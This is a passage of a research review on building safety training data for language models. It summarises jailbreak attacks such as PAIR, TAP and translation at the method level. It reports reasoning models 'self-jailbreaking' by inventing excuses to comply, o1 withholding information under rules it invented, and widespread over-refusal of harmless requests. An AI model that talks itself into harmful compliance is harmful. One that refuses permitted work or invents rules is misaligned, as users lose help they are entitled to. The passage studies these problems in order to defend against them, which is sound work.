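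The over-refusal probably comes from the filter. Because it keeps only prompts that the model refuses in plain form, every target answer is a refusal, and the model is never trained on a disguised prompt that it should answer. The same imbalance caused over-refusal in the models trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some would help. They also chose the final version of each model by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some versions they passed over refused less but had smaller gains in safety.

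The team expected the model's own fresh answers to work better than older ones for two reasons. A developer may have changed the safety policy since the old answers were written, and an older model may have written worse answers. Fresh answers avoid the first problem because they follow the policy the model learned most recently. The evidence on the second is mixed. Gemma 3 27B refused fewer harmless prompts with fresh answers, but Gemini refused more. On the small Gemma 3 4B, the attack success rate was 33.7% with fresh answers and 3.9% with older ones. Models trained on older answers scored consistently but slightly lower on MMLU, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The older answers came from the previous model generation, so answers from even older models might have done more damage.

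### Learning from the model's current answers

In output-level training, the target answers stay fixed while the model changes. This may be a weakness, because the model could learn to reproduce a particular refusal after a particular style of attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed answers with new ones that the model writes throughout training.

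They start with two copies of the same model. The copy in training, the student, receives the attack prompt and writes an answer. The other copy, the teacher, never changes. It receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The training signal at token t is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\delta_t = \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{attack}}, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{plain}}, y_{<t})$$

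If the student starts to comply by writing a word that it gave a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives a probability of 0.001, the difference in natural log probability is about 6.7, and training makes the word less likely. If both give a refusal word the same probability, the difference is zero and the student has nothing to correct. The student can find its own way of refusing because it gets feedback on what it wrote and has no fixed text to copy.

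The training data contained only 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with one attack prompt. On 100 other requests with the same kind of attack, the on-policy method and output-level training both reduced attack success rates from 32–38% to below 5%. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker could make up to 40 attempts per request and succeeded if any attempt worked.

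| Model | No added training | Output-level | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which cover 83 requests per model. The output-level rates average 9.6%, whereas the abstract implies about 13% and the main text gives 5%. The on-policy method did better on both Qwen models whichever figure is used, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

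Capability falls more than the paper's title suggests. The next table shows scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model and training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, output-level | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
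| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, output-level | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no added training | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, output-level | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

On-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and it made all three models worse at following instructions. Few developers would accept losses of this size for better refusals. The method preserved far more of gpt-oss-20b's ability than output-level training did, which left that model almost unusable. The 0.0% attack success rate for output-level training on gpt-oss-20b therefore means very little, since a model that can no longer answer ordinary questions can't give an attacker much help.

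The comparison may also be unfair to output-level training. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for it than for the on-policy method, and trained on the same 100 examples five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues trained on a larger set once and saw no comparable collapse. Milder training might have done less damage, but it might also have given less protection.

It is also unclear how often the on-policy models refuse harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Han and colleagues state that output-level training caused much more over-refusal on gpt-oss-20b, but they give no rates for either method. The on-policy method also needs more computing power, because the student must write new answers at every step and the teacher must score them.

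### What each choice assumes

None of these studies compares all four choices on the same model, so it isn't clear which works best. But each choice depends on different conditions, and a developer can check which of those conditions hold.

Training a model to refuse at the start of its answer assumes that the prompt contains enough information to reveal the harm and that an attacker can't control how the answer begins. Both assumptions are reasonable for plain requests but doubtful for complex attack instructions. Training it to refuse at any point in the answer relaxes them, but the harm still has to become visible in the answer before the damage is done. This approach also requires harmful answers to train on, which the developer must produce and keep secure.

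Safe-completions depend on a policy that can separate safe information from dangerous details, and on reward models that apply it correctly. If a reward model fails to detect a dangerous detail, it will give the answer a high score for both safety and helpfulness, and reinforcement learning will make such answers more common. In a specialised field such as biology, judging whether a detail is dangerous may require knowledge the reward model lacks.

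Consistency training depends on the model already handling the plain request well. If the model answers a harmful request when asked directly, training on that pair would teach it to answer the disguised version too. The filter in the Irpan study removes these cases, but the model then gets no training on the requests it handles worst. The on-policy method has the same limit, since the teacher can only pass on its own behavior. Mistaken refusals also spread. For instance, a model that wrongly refuses a plain question about medication doses would learn to refuse it in other forms too.

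It also treats everything around the request as irrelevant, but context should sometimes change the answer. A bare request for a threatening letter may deserve a refusal, while a novelist who needs one for a scene may have a good reason to ask. If the training data always pairs the fictional version with the refusal given to the bare request, the model will learn to ignore that difference.

Developers can combine some of these choices. Irpan and colleagues suggest starting the model's own refusal at a random point in its answer to the attack prompt, which would combine consistency training with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. This could make the refusals deeper, but the model would still be trained on its own decisions about which requests to refuse.

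## How is safety data made for models that reason before answering?

Most of the target answers described so far contain only text that the user sees. A *reasoning model* writes a chain of thought before it answers, which can be thousands of words long, so a developer also has to decide what the reasoning should look like.

Reasoning can help defend against complex attack instructions because it lets the model work out what a disguised request is asking before it answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user encodes a request for help with avoiding the police and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its reasoning, the o1 model decodes the message, identifies the trick and refuses. A model that has to decide in its first few words can't do this. But a model can also reason its way into complying.

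### How a model reasons its way past a refusal

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open reasoning models that developers had made by further training chat models on mathematics, science or code. On 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test, attack success rates were below 5% for the original chat models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples.

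Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, followed reasoning that contained an excuse for complying. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model's reasoning assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the prompt didn't suggest this. Other excuses were that the request was for a story or research. Attackers put the same excuses in their prompts to disguise harmful requests, but here the model generated them.

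The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, and in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases they described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning.

To test whether the excuses affected the outcome, Yong and Bach took 102 hand-checked cases from s1.1 and had the model rewrite each excuse sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. They also measured how strongly the model internally represented the request as harmful. This score fell by 2.9 points after an original excuse and barely changed after a rewritten sentence. Artificially raising the score after an excuse made the model refuse more often. The excuses are therefore probably a cause of compliance, although at least 40% of the harmful answers had some other cause.

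Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that three DeepSeek-R1 models resisted WildJailbreak's attacks much better with reasoning turned off. Few developers would give up reasoning altogether, so safety data has to teach the model either to reason well about a harmful request or to refuse before it starts reasoning.

### Reasoning over a written policy

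OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* in December 2024 for its o-series models. It teaches the model the text of a written safety policy. Earlier methods used the policy only to label or score training answers, so the model had to infer the rules from those answers.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, it places the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions and has the model write its reasoning and an answer, so nobody has to write either by hand. A reward model that is also given the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. The reasoning still refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. Finally, reinforcement learning with the same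 reward model improves how the model uses its reasoning.

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 28.7% of the time and o1 did so 8% of the time. On XSTest, GPT-4o refused 7.6% of harmless prompts and o1 refused 6%. The biggest difference was on prompts that combined text and images, where GPT-4o refused 52% of the harmless ones and o1 refused 4%, although o1 also gave more unsafe answers (4%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o). OpenAI also reports that o1 was significantly better at resisting known attacks.

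These are two different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the safety data. The attacks may also have been unusually easy for o1 to resist. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that their designers had aimed them at models that don't reason about a policy, and that attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the reasoning.

A model that reasons about rules can also invent them. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts and found 91 in which the model withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In a similar case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application after deciding that this would be cheating. Such cases are rare, but XSTest would miss them because the prompts that trigger them don't resemble harmful requests.

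### Checking the request first

Yang and colleagues developed Safety Chain-of-Thought, a method that trains ordinary chat models to reason explicitly about safety before answering. They began with 4,994 short harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in slang and uncommon dialects, or with added role-play, expert endorsements and other kinds of persuasion. The target answer for each harmful request summarises what the user wants, states whether the request falls into any of eight harmful categories and why, and then refuses. For harmless requests, the target contains the same kind of check, followed by the original model's answer.

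The team tested 26 kinds of attack on two models. After training, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of role-play attacks on Mistral-7B fell from 72% to 2%, but the automated GCG attack still succeeded 38% of the time.

Some of these attacks resembled the training prompts. The slang, dialect and persuasion prompts in the test came from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied the examples that GPT-4o-mini imitated when it wrote the training prompts. Translated requests are a better test because the training rewrites didn't include translation. They also show the clearest benefit from reasoning. For requests in Malayalam, the attack success rate on Llama was 38% before training, 25% after training without the reasoning, and 3% after training with it. For Tamil, the rates were 34%, 23% and 2%. Summarising the request probably helps the model connect unfamiliar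 wording with a familiar kind of harm.

When the team left out the harmless examples, almost every attack failed, but both models also scored zero on school mathematics and general knowledge, apparently because they had learned to refuse everything. With the harmless examples included, Llama's mathematics score fell only from 85.7% to 85.3%. However, the harmless examples were everyday requests, none of them written to look like attacks, and the main results don't include an over-refusal rate.

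### Checks inside the reasoning

*Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to assess their reasoning as they write it, because a single check at the start can't catch an excuse that appears halfway through. For the training data, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and answers for everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from AdvBench. Each reasoning step ends with a marker that labels it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. DeepSeek-R1 proposed the markers, and a separate safety classifier then corrected them.

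The model learns to reproduce all of this text, and an additional loss trains it to choose the right marker:

$$\ell_{\text{marker}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log P(m^+) - \log P(m^-)\big) = -\log \frac{P(m^+)}{P(m^+) + P(m^-)}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, m⁺ is the correct marker and m⁻ is its opposite. If the model gives the correct marker a probability of 0.6 and the opposite one 0.3, the loss is about 0.41. Lowering the opposite marker's probability to 0.01 reduces the loss to about 0.02. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it specifically penalises confusing safe steps with unsafe ones.

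Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on existing attack prompts from JailbreakBench. Prompts produced by PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, succeeded 52% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 1% after training. On the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the rate fell from 46% to 2%. The method was less reliable on Vicuna-7B, where the success rate of human-written attacks fell from 92% to 37%. Without the markers, that rate was 82%, so the markers contributed to the improvement.

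It is less clear that the model needs to write the checks when it answers a user. Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained reasoning models with their reasoning cut off almost immediately. PAIR's success rate on QwQ-32B was then 8%, slightly worse than the 2% with full reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it was 30% without the reasoning and 24% with it, compared with 69% before training. One explanation is that practice at judging each step strengthens the model's general tendency to refuse. But Chen and colleagues found that turning off reasoning makes even untrained models safer. Zhu and colleagues did not test untrained models with reasoning turned off, so their results can't separate the effect of training from the effect of turning off reasoning.

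### Drafting an answer and then checking it

The experiments with late refusals suggested that harm can be easier to recognise in an answer than in a disguised prompt. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the ReSA dataset around this idea in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. A model trained on ReSA first summarises the answer it would give, then checks the summary against a safety policy. If the summary passes, the model writes the full answer, and otherwise it refuses. The user sees only the full answer or the refusal.

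Most of the prompts came from WildJailbreak. The team added more by applying three published attack methods to harmful and harmless requests. A model without safety training drafted answers to the harmful prompts, and an ordinary chat model drafted answers to the harmless ones. The team then used Llama Guard, a classifier, to keep only harmful prompts with unsafe drafts and harmless prompts with safe drafts. Other models shortened each draft to a few sentences and wrote the safety check. The team removed examples whose check contradicted itself, for instance by calling a draft unsafe without finding any violation.

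This left 80,426 examples, of which 56% are harmless, including 29,072 prompts written in the form of attacks. For 524 prompts about self-harm, the target is a supportive answer instead of a refusal, much like a safe-completion.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, with Llama Guard as the judge. The average covers plain requests and seven kinds of attack. PAIR and TAP both adapt their prompts to the model under attack, and TAP was not used to create the training data.

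| Training | PAIR attacks answered | TAP attacks answered | Average attack success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 73.8 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 6.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 67.1 | 39.6 | 28.3 | 5.2 |
| ReSA | 30.4 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| ReSA format with reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The improvement over WildJailbreak comes at least partly from the form of the target answers. When Cao and colleagues trained a model on 63,000 ReSA examples that used only WildJailbreak prompts, it resisted several attacks better than a model trained on all 262,000 original examples. Adding prompts from the other attack methods improved protection against attacks not in the training data, including TAP.

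The hidden draft may itself contain harmful content. A developer can hide it from users, but anyone running an open model can read it. Reinforcement learning reduces this risk by rewarding the model for a safe summary as well as a safe final answer. This also changes the method, because the model learns not to write the unsafe draft that the check was meant to catch. Llama Guard supplied the safety reward, which could have made the results in the last row of the table look better than they were, but the average attack success rate was also low, at 0.4%, when measured with an independent classifier.

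Reinforcement learning reduced refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest, but the published averages imply that the refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written like attacks rose from 0.8% to 4.0%. That is still low, probably in part because the training data included many such prompts. Training on safety reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate on harmless prompts. In the same study, RealSafe-R1, which was trained on safety reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, refused 48.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

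Cao and colleagues also trained a model with their own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Attack prompts that PAIR had developed against another model succeeded 15.3% of the time against this model and 10.2% of the time against the model trained on ReSA by fine-tuning alone. Both models refused 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The difference in attack success is modest, and because the comparison used a reproduction of OpenAI's method, it doesn't show how ReSA compares with o1.

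### Deciding before the reasoning starts

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach in March 2026. Their method, PreSafe, trains the model to refuse a harmful request before it writes any reasoning, and to reason as usual about a harmless one.

They first collect refusal decisions from a safer model, which can be the same model with its reasoning turned off. A small classifier learns to predict these decisions and then gives each training prompt a probability of refusal. During fine-tuning, a temporary extra component predicts the same probability from the reasoning model's internal states after it has read the prompt. The full loss is:

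$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average}\big[-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here q is the classifier's probability of refusal, p is the prediction from the reasoning model's internal states, and λ is the weight of this part of the loss. If q is 0.95, a prediction of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss before weighting, and a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.22. Reducing the loss changes the internal states so that they carry a clearer signal about whether to refuse. The team removes the extra component after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

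The training set has about 5,000 harmful prompts in various attack styles and 3,000 harmless prompts, all from GPT-5. Chen and colleagues compared the result with Reasoning-to-Defend and the dataset from *SafeChain* (2025), an early attempt to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages across six reasoning models.

| Training | PAIR attacks answered | StrongREJECT plain requests answered | WildJailbreak attacks answered | Ordinary harmless requests refused |
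|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4–69.1 | 26.0–67.0 | 51.2–64.4 | 4.0–16.8 |
| SafeChain | 23.5–53.1 | 38.8–51.6 | 36.8–48.0 | 1.0–11.0 |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | 0.0–39.5 | 1.5–16.3 | 32.6–65.0 | 37.2–71.8 |
| PreSafe | 0.0–3.7 | 2.9–7.1 | 14.0–24.8 | 7.0–13.8 |

SafeChain gave the models little protection, and on the two Qwen3 models it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests. Its StrongREJECT figures are uncertain because the paper reports the same numbers as attack success rates in one table and as refusal rates in another. Under either reading, the models still answered roughly half of the requests. *SafeChain* itself reports better results than existing datasets on two small DeepSeek-R1 models, but that comparison covers only datasets available in early 2025.

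In tests by Chen and colleagues, Reasoning-to-Defend stopped most plain harmful requests but made the models refuse between 37% and 72% of ordinary harmless ones. This is hard to reconcile with the original study by Zhu and colleagues, where training hardly reduced the models' willingness to answer XSTest's harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, which was also the source of Reasoning-to-Defend's harmless training examples, so these requests should have been easy. The difference may be partly because Zhu and colleagues tested over-refusal on ordinary chat models, while Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models. Chen and colleagues may also have trained their version differently.

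The two studies also report different results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model before additional training. In the earlier study, Zhu and colleagues report that human-written attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while Chen and colleagues later report 66.6%. Zhu and colleagues used a classifier to look for unsafe content, but Chen and colleagues counted every failure to refuse, so a confused or harmless reply would count as a successful attack only in the later study.

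PreSafe had the best overall results, but they depended on the signal from the classifier. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data without that signal, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 53.6% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 18.8% for the full method. However, a model that decides whether to answer before reasoning can't use its reasoning to recognize a disguised harmful request. This may be why PreSafe nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but still failed on 14% to 25% of WildJailbreak's attacks.

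The over-refusal figures for PreSafe may also be too low, because the test used 500 ordinary requests and no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that decides quickly is more likely to misjudge those. Refusing around 10% of ordinary requests would already be a serious problem for most products. However, the untrained models had similar rates, so the judge may have counted some other poor answers as refusals.

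### How many examples are enough?

Safety reasoning seems to need little data. The WildJailbreak experiment on a base model used tens of thousands of examples, but Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples from ReSA protected Qwen2.5-7B about as well as the full set of 80,426. They made 15 training passes over the small set and two over the full set, so the small set still involved far fewer examples, even counting repeats.

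That result covers only plain requests and three kinds of attack, and none of the attacks adapted to the trained model. In the WildJailbreak experiment, extra data helped most against unfamiliar attacks, so the full dataset might still be better against PAIR and TAP.

*STAR-1* uses 1,000 examples whose reasoning is based on written safety policies, much as in deliberative alignment. Fine-tuning reasoning models on them improved safety by an average of 40% across four tests. Yong and Bach showed that a small part of this dataset could prevent most of the damage they had found. They added random samples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples behind s1.1, and retrained the original chat model on the mix. With 50 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on two tests.

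So few examples can plausibly be enough because these models have already had safety training and can still recognise harmful requests. The new examples mainly have to teach them to act on that recognition while reasoning, which is much less than a base model would have to learn.

After training on the 50 examples, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach found that the training had made it less inclined to comply in general, which could also make it refuse harmless requests more often. Their main results don't measure over-refusal. They also mostly concern plain requests, so they don't establish that 50 examples would protect a model against complex attack instructions.

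### The cost in reasoning ability

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning. A 2025 paper cited in *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) calls this the *safety tax* and states in its subtitle that safety alignment makes large reasoning models "less reasonable". Later results suggest that the loss depends heavily on the method and that developers can sometimes avoid most of it.

In the original study, Reasoning-to-Defend lowered reasoning models' test scores by at most about four percentage points, and some scores rose. Those tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and common sense, which don't need long reasoning. When Chen and colleagues tested two DeepSeek-R1 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, Reasoning-to-Defend lowered the scores on all three of their tests. SafeChain and PreSafe caused little or no loss on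 the same tests, but SafeChain also did little for safety, while PreSafe improved it substantially.

Using less safety data also seems to help. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples reduced scores by an average of 1.1% across five reasoning tasks. Yong and Bach found no loss when they mixed 50 of those examples into the reasoning training. Mixing may help because the model keeps training on mathematics and science while it learns to refuse, whereas separate safety training afterwards can overwrite some of what it learned. Yong and Bach did not compare mixed and separate training with the same amount of data, so the smaller number of examples could also explain the difference.

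Training Llama-3.1-8B on all 80,426 ReSA examples lowered its average score for mathematics, programming and general knowledge from 61.9% to 59.8%, and the version with reinforcement learning scored 57.6%. Ordinary training on WildJailbreak lowered the average more, to 54.5%, so ReSA's extra reasoning doesn't seem to be the main source of the loss.

Safety reasoning also takes time. Training on ReSA increased the time Qwen2.5-7B needed for a set of 500 mathematics problems from 58 to 77 seconds. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without a draft or check taught the model to skip these steps on everyday questions, which cut the time to 62 seconds. On harmful prompts, the model trained on ReSA took 46 seconds, compared with 177 for the original, because it gave short refusals instead of long harmful answers.

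## Why does safety data make models refuse harmless requests, and what reduces it?

Over-refusal appeared in some of the first open experiments on safety fine-tuning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 100 to 2,000 safety examples, and trained early Llama and Falcon models on each mixture. Each safety example paired a harmful request with an answer written by GPT-3.5-turbo, usually a refusal. The requests came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which hired workers had tried to get harmful answers from a model.

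A small amount of safety data produced most of the safety improvement. Without any, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the training mixture, made its answers much less harmful, and the paper's summary gives 3% as the effective amount. With 2,000 examples, or 9% of the mixture, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

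General tests did not reveal this over-refusal. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.2% without safety data and 33.0% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model refused so much because the data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Later studies found a similar effect from adding more safety data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that additional safety examples improved safety less and less while noticeably increasing refusals on XSTest. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three chat models on school mathematics, and the safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. With one safety dataset, Aegis, a larger share sometimes raised the attack success rate.

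Fine-tuning in general explains little of this over-refusal. When Gupta and colleagues trained their two models only on plain harmless prompts, refusals of harmless prompts written in the form of attacks rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with 60 to 76 points after training on the hardest attack prompts.

### Harmless content that becomes tied to refusal

Xue and colleagues trace the problem to the harmless parts of harmful requests, such as everyday objects, ordinary actions and phrases like "can you help me". Most harmful requests contain such parts, which they call *refusal triggers*. Training makes the model more likely to refuse the whole request, but the example doesn't identify which part justifies the refusal, so the model can learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts too.

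One of their training requests asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. GPT-4o extracted the trigger by removing the harmful intent, which left a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. It then rewrote the trigger at three levels, each further from the original.

The team tested these versions on an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything before the new training. The table shows how often it refused them before and after safety training that weighted the refusal term in the training objective at α = 0.2.

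| Version | Filing-cabinet example | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | Open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| Level 1: same content, new wording | The same request, rephrased | 3.2 | 70.6 |
| Level 2: one detail may go | No mention of "legally" | 3.2 | 64.3 |
| Level 3: any details may go | Obtain documents safely from an office, with no cabinet | 2.0 | 45.4 |

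Rephrasing the trigger made almost no difference, so the model had not simply memorised particular words. Refusals fell clearly only when the objects and actions changed. Over-refusal is therefore harder to fix than it would be if the model only reacted to certain words, because a harmless user can reword a question and still get a refusal.

Llama 2 showed a similar decline, from 66.9% to 31.7%. Part of that decline probably did not come from the new training, because the original Llama 2 already refused 22.2% of the triggers but only 3.2% of the level 3 versions. The Llama 3 decline is easier to attribute to the training, because that model's refusal rate hardly varied between versions beforehand.

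Xue and colleagues also compared internal states in a Llama 2 model they had trained on refusals alone. They gave it ordinary user prompts from a test called Koala. For each prompt, they took the internal state at the last token and found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar states. The prompts the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered were.

This similarity fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the rewording test. The state at the last token also reflects what the model is about to write, and this model refused about 95% of the triggers. Two prompts could therefore have similar states just because the model was about to refuse both. Measuring the similarity in the original model, before it learned the new refusals, would help rule out that possibility.

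### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

If harmless content in the training requests causes the problem, showing the model the same content with helpful answers should reduce it. Xue and colleagues tried this with 248 harmless lookalikes made from the triggers and compared the result with the usual approach of adding about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The table shows percentages for the Llama 3 model, and lower is better in every row.

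| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused: OR-Bench, hard set | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmless prompts refused: Koala (ordinary requests) | 5.00 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Harmless prompts refused: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Harmless prompts refused: SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.80 | 99.10 | 5.40 |
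| Harmful requests answered: SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |

The matched lookalikes nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics and database questions. They helped much less on OR-Bench's hard set, a set of harmless prompts that strong models tend to refuse. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, still far below the untrained model's 85.71%. Results on Qwen2.5 were similar, with refusals on the hard set falling from 99.55% to 51.55% and harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rising from 0.45% to 4.85%.

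The paper's table contradicts its claim that the method brought refusals below their level before training. On Llama 3, all five refusal rates were higher after training. On Qwen2.5, four were higher and the fifth was zero both before and after. All these rates are approximate because the team counted refusals by matching stock phrases.

The model trained with general examples is also a weak baseline. It refused almost every school mathematics problem. Bianchi and colleagues used eight times as many safety examples with a similar amount of Alpaca data, and their models still answered general instructions. Something else in the training, perhaps too many passes over the refusals, may have made the baseline refuse so often. If so, matched lookalikes would bring a smaller improvement over a well-trained model.

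The matched lookalikes reduced over-refusal more than the general harmless examples did, and the weight given to the data doesn't explain the difference. The lookalikes had far less weight than the general examples if the team summed the losses, and the same weight if it averaged them.

How closely the harmless examples matched the harmful requests seems to have mattered. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from level 2 and level 3 rewrites, refusals of ordinary Koala requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, about as high as with Alpaca. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. A developer may therefore get little benefit from harmless examples that share the harmful requests' general topic but not their specific objects and actions.

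Safety fell more with reinforcement learning. In that experiment, matched lookalikes reduced refusals on OR-Bench's hard set from 98.5% to 57.1%, but harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. These were plain requests, so the main experiments don't measure how the lookalikes would affect resistance to disguised ones.

### The stock refusal sentence

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing the answers to harmful prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* splits a typical refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow it. The researchers took 256 examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data, edited the answers to keep or remove each part, and trained base models on these and 1,024 general examples.

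The table shows the results in percent. "Not fully answered" includes partial refusals and needlessly cautious replies to XSTest's harmless prompts. The harmful requests are plain ones from the MaliciousInstruct test.

| Target answer to harmful prompts | Llama 3.1: harmless not fully answered | Llama 3.1: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless not fully answered | Mistral: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
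| Stock sentence and reasons | 61 | 2 | 51 | 0 |
| Stock sentence only | 52 | 2 | 44 | 1 |
| Reasons only | 29 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 20 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

Removing the stock opening sentence halved over-refusal on both models, which is consistent with harmless content triggering refusals. When hundreds of different requests get the same opening, the model can learn to produce it in response to anything those requests have in common. An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal only fits requests about counterfeiting, so the model is less likely to give it in response to a request that is only vaguely similar.

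Moving the sentence from the beginning of the answer to the end also reduced Llama's over-refusal from 61% to 40%. Once a model opens with an apology, the rest of the answer is usually consistent with it, as Qi and colleagues showed with base models.

Safety worsened slightly on the plain requests, where harmful answers rose by three to eight points. On four tests that included attack prompts, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on full refusals, with average attack success rates of 20% versus 21% for Llama and 15% versus 16% for Mistral. The experiment used only 256 safety examples and no harmless lookalikes, so it doesn't show whether changing the answers would still help in a dataset that already contains many lookalikes.

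### Generating lookalikes that models refuse

Removing the harm from existing requests produces harmless lookalikes that are close to the training data but may be too easy for a strong model. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for harder ones. Its dataset has about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories of sensitive topics.

The process starts with harmful prompts from existing safety datasets. A language model extracts the people, places, objects and concepts in these prompts and records the relationships between them in networks. The networks give later steps varied material, since language models tend to repeat themselves when they write thousands of prompts without such guidance.

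One model, the generator, then uses a network to write a prompt that sounds harmful but has a harmless purpose. A second model, the discriminator, judges whether the prompt is unsafe. The pipeline also sends the prompt to several chat models and keeps it only if at least one refuses. A final model checks that the refused prompt is harmless. If a prompt fails, the generator tries again with the discriminator's feedback. The team also removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, and people checked the test prompts.

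Each target answer has four parts. It first distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, then answers the safe one in detail. Next it explains what would be risky and suggests that the user clarify the purpose or consult a professional. It ends with a short summary that repeats the need for caution. DeepSeek-R1 generated a second set of answers, each with a chain of thought, for training reasoning models.

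Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. For ordinary chat models, the general data came from the Tulu 3 mixture, which already included safety examples. For reasoning models, it came from OpenThoughts, which contains reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of satisfactory answers before and after adding FalseReject.

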